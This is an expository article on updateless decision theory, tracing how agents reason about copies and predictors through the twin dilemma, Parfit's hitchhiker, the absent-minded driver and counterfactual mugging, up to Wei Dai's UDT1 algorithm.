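# Updateless decision theory and control over one's copies through a shared policy

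## Copies, policies and the question of control

Updateless decision theory is a theory of rational choice in which an agent follows the complete rule for acting that would have looked best before it learned anything, rather than choosing the act that looks best given everything it now knows. Wei Dai proposed the theory in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The forum's reference page, *Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the theory's history and definitions. The theory is interesting largely for what it implies about copies. Suppose someone duplicates a decision-maker exactly and puts the two in separate rooms, so far apart that nothing either does can reach the other. In what sense, if any, can one of them decide what the other does?

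A copy here is another instance of the same decision procedure. It might be in the next room, in another possible world, or inside the computer of someone trying to predict what the original will do. What the copy is made of hardly matters, and Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, allowed for replicas made of flesh and blood, bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus.

### The identical twins

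The philosopher Joe Carlsmith presents a very simple version of the problem in *Can you control the past?* (2021). Two AI systems are exact copies and deterministic, so the same input always yields the same output. Each wants money for itself and doesn't care about the other. Each sees exactly the same things: a room, a whiteboard and some markers. Each must either send the other $1,000,000, at no cost to itself, or keep $1,000. They are so far apart that each will have chosen before news of the other's choice could reach it.

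Lewis used the same sums, and credited Robert Nozick with an earlier version about twins. One agent's winnings look like this:

| | The copy sends | The copy keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| The agent keeps | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the probabilities of the outcomes may vary with the act only where the dependence is causal, not merely evidential. Nothing the agent does affects the copy, so the agent holds fixed the probability, *s*, that it already gave to the copy's sending. Sending is worth *s* × $1,000,000 and keeping is worth *s* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so keeping is worth $1,000 more whatever *s* is. With *s* at 1%, Carlsmith calculates $11,000 for keeping and $10,000 for sending.

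Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the world. Here, it compares the money it should expect on learning that it had sent with the money it should expect on learning that it had kept. Exact copies with identical inputs act alike, so learning what one did also tells the agent what the other did. The EDT agent sends because it expects $1,000,000 if it sends and $1,000 if it keeps.

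The CDT agent can be quite sure that its copy will match it and still keep the $1,000. Lewis defended this choice, holding that taking the thousand is rational however alike the two are and however certain they are of deciding alike. The other party will do what it does regardless, he argued, so whoever takes the thousand ends up a thousand better off than if he had declined.

Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the disagreement to the columns of tables like the one above. The columns should describe states that are independent of the agent's act, but CDT requires only causal independence, while evidential decision theory requires probabilistic independence. The copy's choice is causally independent of the agent's, so a causal theorist can compare the options column by column and find that keeping pays more in both. An evidential theorist can't use this comparison,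 because the copy's choice is not probabilistically independent of the agent's.

Carlsmith objects that the CDT agent compares its options using sums it should not expect. Nobody who sends in this case should expect $10,000, because the two cells in which the copies act differently never occur. This seems a strong point, but it does not refute Lewis. He was comparing what the agent gets with what it would have got by acting otherwise while the copy's action stayed the same, not forecasting the sender's winnings. It is still disputed whether that comparison should guide the choice when the copy cannot act differently from the agent.

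The theories recommend different acts even when the resemblance is far from perfect. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the two will decide alike, averaged over its two possible acts. Under EDT, sending is better than keeping if *q* exceeds 0.5005, a figure Lewis derived from the ratio of the thousand to the million, so the copy need only match the agent slightly more often than a coin would.

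Lewis's larger aim was to show that this dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicts that the chooser will leave a visible $1,000 untouched. If the predictor simulates the chooser, it is running a copy of the chooser.

### Control without a signal

"Control" here means that the copy's output depends on the agent's own output, even though no signal passes between the two. The dependence is logical, meaning that fixing the output of one computation fixes, or at least constrains, the output of the other. In the twin case the dependence is complete, because both agents run the same procedure on the same input and so produce the same output. Carlsmith illustrates this with whiteboards. An agent that wants certain words to appear on its copy's board need only write them on its own. If it were offered ten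 million dollars to make the two boards differ, it would fail whatever it tried.

This control is odd because it is mutual, with the copy controlling the agent in the same sense, and because it works only through the decision procedure. If a technician forced the agent's hand onto a button, that would not make the copy in the other room press its own.

Carlsmith distinguishes controlling a fact from changing it, in answer to the objection that a deterministic system has nothing left to control. Suppose the copying happens on Monday and the choice on Friday. Carlsmith accepts that Monday's state and the program together already settle what both agents will do, and that nothing on Friday changes Monday's state. But the program arrives at its output through the deliberation on Friday, and if the agent sends, then it was always true that Monday's state led to sending. He thinks this is no worse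 than ordinary choice in a deterministic world, where the past settles the future just as firmly and people still make decisions.

Only one of "both send" and "both keep" is consistent with the program, so a critic could correctly object that they are not both open either. But the agent doesn't yet know which one is consistent, and it finds out by comparing them. This comparison is hard to make precise because it requires reasoning about an output that the program will never produce. *Updateless Decision Theory* lists the logical uncertainty involved, meaning uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has, among the things that nobody has yet properly formalised.

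Some of the strangeness may come from how we picture the agent. *Notes on can you control the past*, a series of comments addressed to Carlsmith, attributes his sense of magic to a faulty framing of this kind. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) distinguishes two ways an agent can think of itself, as a physical object or as an algorithm, in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a conversation between MIRI researchers and staff of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. On the second view, nothing acts at a distance, because the algorithm gives the same answer wherever it runs. The twin case does not require that view, however, because an EDT agent that regards itself as a single physical object will also send.

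### Policies, priors and updating

So far the two copies have seen the same things. Describing what happens when they see different things requires a few more terms, which can be introduced with an example about an umbrella.

A commuter looks at the sky each morning before leaving the house. It is grey on 40% of mornings and clear on 60%. Rain follows on 75% of the grey mornings and 5% of the clear ones. The commuter would pay $1 to avoid carrying an umbrella and $5 to avoid getting soaked.

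The commuter's *observation* is everything he has learned by the time he chooses, here the colour of the sky. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to every observation he might make. He has four policies to choose from: always take the umbrella, never take it, take it only under a grey sky, or take it only under a clear one. His *prior* is the set of probabilities he assigns before he looks, including a 33% chance of rain. *Updating* means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what he has observed, which raises the chance of rain from 33% to 75% if the sky is grey. A judgement is *ex ante* if he makes it from the standpoint he had before observing anything.

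He could now decide in two ways. The first is to look at the sky, update, and then pick an act. Taking the umbrella costs $1. Leaving it at home has an expected cost of $3.75 under a grey sky and 25 cents under a clear one, so he takes it when the sky is grey and leaves it when the sky is clear.

Or he could rank the four policies ex ante, using only his prior:

| Policy | Expected cost per morning |
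|---|---|
| Always take it | $1.00 |
| Never take it | $1.65 |
| Take it only if grey | $0.55 |
| Take it only if clear | $2.10 |

The best policy is the one he would have followed anyway. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* says that the two methods yield the same policy in normal problems. The umbrella example shows why. A policy's expected cost is the sum of one part for grey mornings and one for clear mornings, and nothing he would do on a clear morning affects what happens to him on a grey one. He can therefore minimize each part separately.

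Copies and predictors can break that separation, because an agent's payoff may then depend on what it would have done given an input it never received. The best policy may therefore include acts that don't look best after updating. An updateless agent follows the policy that is best by its prior, and uses its observation only to look up which act the policy assigns. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) compare "ex ante policy optimisation" with CDT and EDT, and observe that in Newcomb's problem it agrees with EDT in taking only the opaque box.

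### Two choices, four theories

CDT and EDT differ on whether an agent should count only what an option causes or everything the option is evidence for. Updatelessness concerns a separate question, whether the agent should judge acts after updating or whole policies by its prior. Either answer to the first question is compatible with either answer to the second, so there are four combinations rather than a single spectrum running from CDT through EDT to updatelessness. A CDT agent that chooses a policy as soon as it comes into existence follows updateless CDT, and an EDT agent that does the same follows updateless EDT. Carlsmith describes the updateless pair this way in the MIRI/OP exchange, and Abram Demski of MIRI had already named them in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017).

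In the twin case they come out as follows.

| | Judges acts after updating | Judges policies by its prior |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | CDT: keeps $1,000 | Updateless CDT: sends, if it chooses its policy before the copying |
| Evidential | EDT: sends | Updateless EDT: sends |

The condition in the top right cell matters because, before the copying, a policy is a cause of what both later agents do, so even someone who counts only causal effects will want a policy that sends. Once the copy exists, a CDT agent choosing a policy can affect only its own behaviour, so it keeps the $1,000. *Updateless Decision Theory* likewise observes that, when a predictor scans an agent and simulates it, a CDT agent will commit itself before the scan and refuse afterwards. Updateless CDT can thus reach the cooperative answer without appealing to control over a distant copy, if its starting point is early enough.

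Garrabrant doubts that causal and evidential reasoning often disagree once an agent is updateless, and says that formal examples need an agent with peculiar beliefs about itself. Demski constructed an example in which a hunter destroys every robot that likes smoking, whether or not it smokes, and the robots cannot inspect their own preferences. An EDT robot that likes smoking will mostly abstain, because smoking would be evidence that the hunter will destroy it. A CDT robot smokes, reasoning that abstaining would not save any robot. Going updateless does not help the EDT robot, since there is no useful state of greater ignorance from which it could choose. Demski admits that these are badly designed agents, so the example shows that the choice between causal and evidential reasoning can still matter for updateless agents, but perhaps not much about how often it does. *The entangled dimensions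 of decision theory*, a LessWrong post that maps such combinations, cautions more generally that almost any combination can be written down, but requiring consistency over time rules some of them out.

### When the copies see different things

In a variant of the twin case, the only change is that the agent finds itself in a blue hat and its copy in a red one.

Both still run the same procedure, but their inputs now differ, so their choices are no longer guaranteed to match. The procedure could return "send" for blue and "keep" for red without malfunctioning. Carlsmith thinks it very plausible that the two choices would stay strongly correlated despite different hats, and he considers this reason enough to take the correlation into account. He is less sure about differences that bear on the decision itself. Suppose a light in the agent's room shows that the copy has already chosen. Some people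 who see such a light start to think that it's too late to influence anything and that they might as well keep the money. The copy saw no light to prompt that thought, so it is unclear whether its choice still correlates with the agent's.

Whatever hats or lights they see, the two copies share exactly the same policy, the rule that determines what each does given what it sees. In the MIRI/OP exchange, Demski distinguishes three things an agent might think it is choosing: the act of this one instance, a single act for all its instances, or its policy. The second and third are equivalent when the copies have identical inputs, but not when one sees a blue hat and the other a red one. Updateless decision theory's central thesis about copies is that, when their inputs differ, an agent can control what its copy does only by choosing the policy they share, and it must choose that policy as if it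 had not yet learned what it alone knows.

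## Before 2009: keeping to a plan, and the absent-minded driver

Updateless decision theory draws on two older lines of thought. In the 1980s and 1990s, philosophers asked whether someone should carry out a plan he made for good reasons but would now do better to drop. In 1997, economists asked what someone should do when another instance of himself faces the same choice and will reason the same way.

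### The hitchhiker in the desert

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines that his car has broken down in a desert at night. He stops the only other motorist nearby and promises her a reward for taking him home, but he can't pay until they arrive. He also can't lie convincingly. If he expects to break his promise, she will notice and leave him there.

Philosophers now call this case Parfit's hitchhiker. Suppose the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the hitchhiker, dying in the desert is worth nothing, and the reward is $1,000. Let *r* be the probability that the motorist correctly reads whether he will pay. If his policy is to pay on arrival, she rescues him with probability *r*, and he then ends up with $999,000. If his policy is to refuse, she rescues him only if she misreads him, which has probability 1 − *r*, and he then keeps the full $1,000,000.

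Paying is therefore worth *r* × $999,000 ex ante, and refusing is worth (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000. If she is right 99% of the time, paying is worth $989,010 and refusing is worth $10,000. Paying is the better policy whenever *r* is above about 0.50025, so she only needs to read faces slightly better than chance.

Once he is home, he is safe whatever he does, and paying only costs him $1,000. A CDT agent refuses because paying now can't cause a rescue that has already happened. An EDT agent also refuses, because he already knows he was rescued, so paying is no longer good news about his chances. EDT did well in the twin case, but here both kinds of agent lose because they update on the rescue before choosing.

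The motorist might make her prediction by imagining what he would do on reaching home. She would then be running a near-copy of him, an agent with a similar but not identical decision procedure, and the near-copy's choice would determine whether he got home. By the time he has to decide whether to pay, he knows that the near-copy chose to pay.

### Carrying out a plan because it was the best plan

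Parfit accepted that it could be rational for the hitchhiker to make himself trustworthy, but denied that this would make it rational to hand over the money. On his view, someone can have good reason to acquire a disposition that later leads him to act irrationally.

David Gauthier rejected this separation. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he defended people he called constrained maximizers, who keep agreements with others disposed to do the same, even when they could gain by cheating. He argued that if it is rational to have such a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Under the test in his paper "Assure and Threaten" (1994), an agent carries on with a plan if he will do better by carrying it out than he would have done had he never adopted it. The hitchhiker's plan easily passes this test, because paying leaves him with $999,000 and without the plan he would almost certainly be dead.

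The same test lets people abandon some plans. If a threat fails to deter, and carrying it out would leave the person who made it worse off than if he had never made it, Gauthier would let him drop it. A fully updateless agent would carry out the failed threat anyway if doing so was part of the policy that was best by its prior. The two views are still close. A passage quoted in Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* credits Gauthier with advocating the choice of whole policies in his 1994 paper, and presents Wei Dai's theory as following from it.

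Edward McClennen gave the most detailed defence of keeping to plans in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He compared three kinds of chooser. A myopic chooser adopts the plan that looks best and drops it when something else looks better. A sophisticated chooser predicts which plans he would drop, and adopts only those he expects to carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and then carries it out because he resolved to. In the desert, the myopic chooser may sincerely intend to pay, but a motorist who can predict that he won't pay will drive off. The sophisticated chooser knows that he would refuse and can't honestly promise otherwise, so he needs something that would force him to pay, such as a binding contract. The resolute chooser promises to pay and keeps his promise.

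McClennen's case for resolute choice was largely pragmatic. The resolute chooser gets more of what he wants, without spending resources to constrain his later choices. To defend it, McClennen had to give up a principle called separability, under which the right choice at any point depends only on what can still happen, as if the agent were starting afresh. The commuter with the umbrella loses nothing by accepting separability, but the hitchhiker does, because what he would do at home affects what happens to him in the desert.

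Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, makes a similar point about a later, policy-based version of CDT. This version ignores what the agent has observed, which Barnett argues is a virtue when the agent needs to give reliable assurances, though it looks odd. These arguments don't settle whether the man safely at his own front door has a reason to pay, which philosophers still dispute.

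### Two junctions that look alike

The hitchhiker wants to change his plan because he has learned something. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) found a case in which someone seems to have reason to change his plan even though he has learned nothing unexpected.

A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home along a motorway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he can't turn back and will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. He knows he is absent-minded and won't be able to tell, when he reaches a junction, whether it is the first or the second.

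He therefore has the same observation at both junctions, so any policy must treat them alike. In this respect he resembles the identical twins more than the hitchhiker, except that his two instances act one after the other, and the second acts only if the first drives on. The problem can also arise without forgetfulness. Piccione and Rubinstein mention J. R. Isbell's 1957 interpretation, in which the decision-maker is an organisation of many agents who share the same interests, act at different points and follow common instructions.

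If he must settle on a fixed act, he can plan either to leave at every junction, which gets him 0, or to drive on at every junction, which gets him 1, so he plans to drive on. When he reaches a junction, he thinks it equally likely to be either, since his plan takes him past both. Leaving now looks worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is better than the 1 he gets by driving on to the motel. But if this reasoning would have led him to leave at the first junction, he can't be at the second, so he must be at the first and ought to drive on. The same reasoning can then repeat indefinitely.

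He does better if he can toss a biased coin at each junction. Let *p* be the probability that he continues. He leaves at the first junction with probability 1 − *p*, gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and reaches the motel with probability *p*². The ex ante value of the plan is

0 × (1 − *p*) + 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The slope of this is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3, where the plan's expected payoff is 4/3. A fair coin would give 5/4. Randomising helps because the driver must act differently at two places he can't tell apart to get home, and a coin sometimes makes him do so.

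### Reconsidering at the junction

Now he arrives at a junction, having planned to continue with probability 2/3. Over many such trips, he would reach the first junction every time and the second on two trips out of three. First junctions would make up 3/5 of all the junctions he reached, so he gives probability 3/5 to being at the first.

Suppose he takes himself to be choosing *p* afresh, for this junction and for the other one if he has yet to reach it. If he is at the first junction, a given *p* is worth 4*p* − 3*p*², as before. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*. Overall it is worth

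3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*).

This is highest at *p* = 1/3, where it equals 9/5, while keeping to 2/3 gives only 8/5. So he wants to leave more often than he planned. Yet if he used *p* = 1/3 at both junctions on every trip, he would average 4 × 1/3 − 3 × 1/9 = 1, no better than driving straight to the motel.

The same trouble arises for any probability below 1, not just 3/5. If *a* is his probability of being at the first junction, his preferred *p* is (7*a* − 3)/(6*a*), or 0 if that is negative. This equals 2/3 only when *a* = 1, and he can hardly be certain that he is at the first junction when his own plan takes him past it two times in three.

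The only value of *p* that he would not want to revise in this way is 4/9. This follows because a driver who continues with probability *p* has *a* = 1/(1 + *p*), and putting that into the formula gives *p* = (4 − 3*p*)/6. Piccione and Rubinstein call this plan time consistent. It is worth 32/27 ex ante, or about 1.19, compared with 4/3 for the best plan, which is not time consistent.

They thought that two reasonable principles conflicted. One is that somebody who has chosen the best plan needn't reconsider it unless his information or tastes change. The other is that he should always maximise his expected payoff given his current beliefs.

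### Taking the other junction as fixed

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) replied that there was no paradox. A driver at one junction can decide only what he does there. He can't change what he did at an earlier junction, and he can't instruct himself at a later one, because he will have forgotten. But he knows that he will reason the same way at both. So he should treat what he does at the other junction as fixed, choose the best act at this one, and check that it matches what he assumed he does at the other.

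Call the probability of continuing here *b* and the probability at the other junction *c*. He is at the first junction with probability 1/(1 + *c*) and at the second with probability *c*/(1 + *c*). If he is at the first, he gets past it with probability *b*, and what lies beyond is then worth 4(1 − *c*) + *c*, or 4 − 3*c*. If he is at the second, his choice is worth 4 − 3*b*. The total is

[*b*(4 − 3*c*) + *c*(4 − 3*b*)]/(1 + *c*) = (4*b* − 6*bc* + 4*c*)/(1 + *c*).

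Raising *b* slightly changes his expected payoff in proportion to 4 − 6*c*. He should therefore drive on for certain if *c* is below 2/3 and leave for certain if *c* is above 2/3, but neither answer matches the *c* he started from. The best plan, *c* = 2/3, is stable after all, and no other plan is. Every choice of *b* is then worth 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from what he expects of himself at the other junction.

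The expression 4 − 6*c* is also the slope of the ex ante value at *p* = *c*. Suppose someone still in the bar raises *p* slightly. At the first junction he gains 4 − 3*p* per unit of increase. At the second he loses 3 per unit, but he gets there only with probability *p*, so the expected loss is 3*p*. At the best *p* the gain and the loss balance. A driver on the road who changes only his present act weighs the same gain and loss, in the same proportions, because he may be at either junction. That is why the same expression appears in both calculations. Piccione and Rubinstein had included a version of this analysis in their original paper and proved that a plan that is best ex ante always passes the test.

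Aumann and his colleagues also addressed the worry that a driver who has learned nothing shouldn't change his expectations. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), they imagined a passenger in a car that turns off at each of two identical junctions with probability 1/2. At the start, the passenger gives probability 1/4 to passing both. At the first junction, which he was certain to reach, he gives it 1/3, because he may already be at the second. He would therefore refuse to pay $30 at the start for a ticket that yields $100 if the car passes both, but would buy the same ticket at a junction. These choices are consistent, because at the start he would also plan to buy at every junction, with an expected profit of $5, so the shift in his beliefs gives him no reason to abandon his plan.

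### What the driver controls

Piccione and Rubinstein replied to their critics in a second paper that year, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*. They accepted that Aumann and colleagues' assumption was plausible, but not that it was the only permissible one. They asked why a driver who decides to exit at one junction should assume that his decision has no bearing on what he will do at an identical junction in identical circumstances. The disagreement resembles the one between CDT and EDT. Aumann and colleagues count only what the driver's act causes, while Piccione and Rubinstein stress that it is also evidence about what he does at the other junction.

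A driver who fully accounts for that evidence gets yet another answer. He must suppose that he picks the same *p* at both junctions, so his probability of being at the first also varies with his choice. Schwarz (2008), in a draft also called *The Absentminded Driver*, works this out by setting *b* equal to *c* in the formula above, which gives (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), with a maximum at about *p* = 0.53.

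| What the driver takes his choice to settle | The resulting *p* | Worth ex ante |
|---|---|---|
| His act at this junction only | 2/3 is stable | 1.33 |
| His acts here and at any later junction | 4/9 is stable | 1.19 |
| His acts at both, and so how likely he is to be at each | 0.53 is best | 1.28 |
| The whole plan, judged before he sets out | 2/3 is best | 1.33 |

The man in the bar controls what happens at both junctions and gets the best result, so the driver's belief that he controls his other self's act is not in itself a mistake. The drivers in the two middle rows go wrong by combining that control with probabilities they have updated on reaching a junction. Any trip that gets past the first junction contains two junctions but pays out only once, so a driver who averages over junctions gives it double weight. Schwarz shows that the discrepancy disappears under a different rule for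 assigning probabilities, which gives each trip its ordinary weight and divides that weight among the trip's junctions. An evidential driver who uses this rule recovers 4*p* − 3*p*² exactly. In *Lost memories and useless coins* (2015), Schwarz finds that the solution depends on both the choice of rule and the choice between CDT and EDT.

Aumann and colleagues' method avoids the double weight, but it gives the driver less guidance than his plan did. At 2/3 he is indifferent between all his options, so he has no reason either to depart from the plan or to follow it. If he has no coin to toss, neither choice is stable. If he expects to drive on at the other junction, he should leave at this one, and if he expects to leave there, he should drive on here. Piccione and Rubinstein thought the puzzle was strongest in this version, and saw no reason to assume that the driver always has a random device.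 He has no such difficulty when he plans in the bar, since driving on gets him 1 and leaving gets him 0.

A method that requires only stability can also allow too many choices. dadadarren (2021), in *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, discusses an example from Aumann and colleagues with three identical junctions. Leaving is worth 7 at the first, 0 at the second and 22 at the third, and driving past all three is worth 2. The best plan is to leave at once, for 7. That is stable, but so is continuing with probability 1/2 at each junction, which is worth only 6.5 at the planning stage. Worse, a driver following the second plan values it at 50/7, or about 7.14, when he reaches a junction. Aumann and colleagues answer that the driver can coordinate with his other selves only at the planning stage, so the plan he made then determines which stable option he follows. dadadarren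 finds this ad hoc, since people who can't communicate often manage to settle on whichever arrangement is best for them. The answer does seem a significant concession, since it means the driver needs his original plan to choose between the stable options.

Wei Dai took up the puzzle in September 2009 in a LessWrong post also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*. He asked why Aumann and colleagues had argued for their more complicated method when the driver could simply remember or recalculate the best plan at each junction and follow it. This driver would continue with probability 2/3, without ever having to work out how likely he was to be at the first junction.

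## 2009: Counterfactual mugging and Wei Dai's first algorithm

When Dai suggested that the driver should just follow his plan, he already had a general theory that recommended this. He had posted it on LessWrong a month earlier, in August 2009. The theory also gave an answer to a coin puzzle that Vladimir Nesov, another contributor, had posted there in March.

### Omega's coin

The puzzle in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) involves Omega, a being that reliably predicts people's choices and never lies. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid $100 on tails. On tails, Omega explains the arrangement and asks for the $100. The coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

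Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin lands tails, paying only costs the agent $100. Nesov rules out the obvious ways of making the choice easier. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so it can't sign a contract in advance, and it will never meet Omega again. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which different outcomes occur in different branches of reality, doesn't help either, because Nesov stipulates that this coin lands tails in practically all branches.

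CDT and EDT agents both refuse. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the value of an act *d* under the two theories as follows:

CDT: E[U | do(D = *d*), Obs = *o*]

EDT: E[U | D = *d*, Obs = *o*]

Here E is the expected value, U is the agent's utility, D is its decision and *o* is what it has observed. The "do" means that the agent treats its act as an outside intervention, which provides no evidence about what led up to it. The formulas differ only in this respect, and they agree here because both take the observation as given. Once *o* includes tails, both formulas value paying at −$100 and refusing at $0.

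Both agents would have agreed to pay if someone had asked early enough, but they have different deadlines. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent and simulating it. *Updateless Decision Theory* gives these answers:

| When someone asks for a commitment | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Agrees | Agrees |
| After the scan, before the agent learns the result | Refuses | Agrees |
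| After the agent learns that the coin landed tails | Refuses | Refuses |

The CDT agent agrees to pay only if it decides before the scan, just as it had to decide before the copying in the twin case. After the scan it refuses, even though it still doesn't know how the coin landed. The EDT agent agrees until it learns the result, provided it regards its choice as evidence of what the copy does. Either agent might also pay after tails if it thought it could be the simulated copy.

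Counterfactual mugging is a harsher test than Parfit's hitchhiker. The hitchhiker who pays is alive because he is the sort of person who pays, but the agent who pays Omega gets nothing in the world where it pays. Philosophers still dispute whether the agent has any reason to pay.

Others had similar ideas before Nesov. Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) has a version of Newcomb's problem in which the box that may hold the million is transparent. Omega fills the box only if it predicts that the chooser would leave the $1,000 behind whether the box looked full or empty. Drescher argued that someone who sees the box empty should still leave the $1,000. According to a comment under Nesov's post, Joshua Von Korff had also devised a version of the mugging, apparently by 2007.

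### Yudkowsky's missing answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had started LessWrong that February, was working on timeless decision theory (TDT), which seemed well suited to such cases. A TDT agent chooses as though it controls the output of the computation it carries out, wherever that computation runs.

Yudkowsky explained the idea in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that are both about to multiply 123 by 456. Suppose someone knows exactly how each calculator is built but hasn't worked out the product. In a standard causal diagram, the two displays should then be independent for her, because she already knows everything physical that they have in common. But if she learns that the one on Mars shows 56,088, she will conclude that the one on Venus does too. To fix this, he added a node to the diagram for the unknown result of the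 calculation, with both displays depending on it.

A TDT agent adds a node of this kind for its own decision and treats itself as setting it. Its copies depend on the same node, and so does any accurate prediction of what it will do. The value of an act A is

Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of the universe),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and the box and arrow mean "if this were so, that would follow". An agent that chooses in this way sends the $1,000,000 to its twin and leaves the visible $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, the full-length paper, adds that CDT and EDT agents would themselves choose to imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems, if they had the option.

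Yudkowsky could not extend timeless decision theory to the mugging. In *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (2009), he raised the stakes to a $1,000 payment and a $1,000,000 prize, and thought it obvious that the agent should pay. An agent that expected to meet many such problems would rewrite itself into one that pays. But he admitted that he had no general theory that gave this answer. When Omega asks for the money, the agent already knows that it won't get the million. Yudkowsky wanted the agent to decide as if it didn't know how the coin had landed, but he had no good formal way to make its choice in one state of knowledge depend on what it would choose in another.

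Yet Yudkowsky also held that a TDT agent pays in Parfit's hitchhiker, even though it already knows it has been rescued. The cases seem to differ because the rescue depends on the hitchhiker's computation, while the coin flip doesn't depend on the agent's. If the hitchhiker supposes that his computation yields "refuse", he must also suppose that he wasn't rescued. In counterfactual mugging, the coin stays tails whatever the agent supposes about its computation, so the agent leaves the larger sum out of its calculation.

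### The agent as a program

Dai had come to the subject by a different route. His *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) includes Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, but not the mugging. It also includes how to reason when one doesn't know which of several observers one is, and how to decide anything if all possible worlds exist. In a comment below the list, he says he was already asking in 1997 how people would deal with probabilities once minds could be copied. *Timeline of decision theory* records an early version of his theory in an email from March 2006.

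Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with source code *S*. Its input, *X*, is a string of bits encoding everything the AI remembers and senses (its observation), and its output, *Y*, is another string (its act). The algorithm can't choose *Y* just by running *S*, because the question is what *S* ought to be.

To compare *Y* with an alternative *Z*, Dai asks what would follow if *S* returned *Y* on input *X*. Any program that calls *S* with that input would receive *Y* instead of *Z* and continue running with it. Dai calls the results the computational consequences of *Y*.

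The logical consequences of *S*'s output extend beyond exact copies of *S*. A program might contain a different subroutine, *S′*, that is written differently but always gives the same output as *S*. Or *S′* might return only the first bit of *S*'s output, or match *S* on only some inputs. Fixing the output of *S* then fixes or constrains the output of *S′*, so the agent should take *S′* into account too. In principle, the theory can therefore handle near-copies as well as exact ones, but only if the agent can work out how the two subroutines are related.

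On this picture, the physical universe is a program that contains *S*, perhaps in many places. An agent that doesn't know which universe it inhabits can consider a list of programs, P₁, P₂ and so on. Each has an execution history, the full record of what happens when it runs. The agent's utility function, U, assigns a value to each list of histories, *E* = ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩. If what the agent wants to happen in one program doesn't depend on what happens in the others, U breaks down into a fixed weight for each program and a value for that program's history. These weights serve as the agent's prior.

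The agent also needs to know which histories would follow from each output, and it usually can't work this out with certainty. Dai simply assumes that it has a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that supplies probabilities for such things. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it as a function M(*X*, *Y*, *E*), which gives the probability that the programs would have the histories *E* if the algorithm returned *Y* on receiving *X*. For any given *X* and *Y*, these probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm doesn't need the full source code of every program, as long as it knows enough to form the estimates. The expected utility of an output is then

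EUₓ(*Y*) = Σ M(*X*, *Y*, *E*) × U(*E*),

where the sum runs over every possible list of histories. The algorithm calculates this for each output it could return and picks the one with the highest value.

That is the complete algorithm, which Dai later named UDT1. It considers possible outputs one at a time, and only for the input it has actually received. Dai fixed this flaw the following year.

The formula separates two kinds of uncertainty. When U includes the weights, they represent uncertainty about which program describes the real world, and nothing the agent observes changes them. M represents uncertainty about what the programs would do. An ordinary Bayesian agent would reduce the weight of heads to zero on learning that the coin had landed tails, but UDT1 has no step that does this.

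### Running the mugging

Dai wrote the mugging as a short program. He reversed Nesov's coin labels, so Omega asks for money on heads. The agent starts with $100. If the coin is heads, the program calls *S* with the input "heads" and deducts $100 if *S* gives. If the coin is tails, the program runs Omega's predictor instead of calling *S* directly, and adds $10,000 if the predictor finds that *S* would give on the input "heads". The agent's utility is the average of its final balances in the two cases.

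Now *S* receives the input "heads". If Omega predicts perfectly, the two possible outputs compare as follows.

| What *S* returns on "heads" | Balance if heads | Balance if tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | 100 |

UDT1 gives the $100. The two rows differ by 4,950, the value Nesov calculated for the policy before the toss, because the tails case still has its original weight of one half.

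Omega can be far from perfect as a predictor. Dai requires only that giving make a prediction of giving sufficiently more likely, and with these stakes a small increase is enough. If giving raises the probability of that prediction by *g*, the agent's expected loss is ½ × $100 and its expected gain is ½ × $10,000 × *g*, so it should give whenever *g* is above 0.01. A predictor that is equally reliable about givers and refusers meets this condition if it is right more than 50.5% of the time.

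No instance of the agent receives the input "tails" in this program. If Omega runs a simulation, the simulated copy also sees "heads", even though the coin in its world has landed tails. Like the identical twins, the agent and its copy therefore have the same observation, and the same output determines what both do, although they are in different possible worlds.

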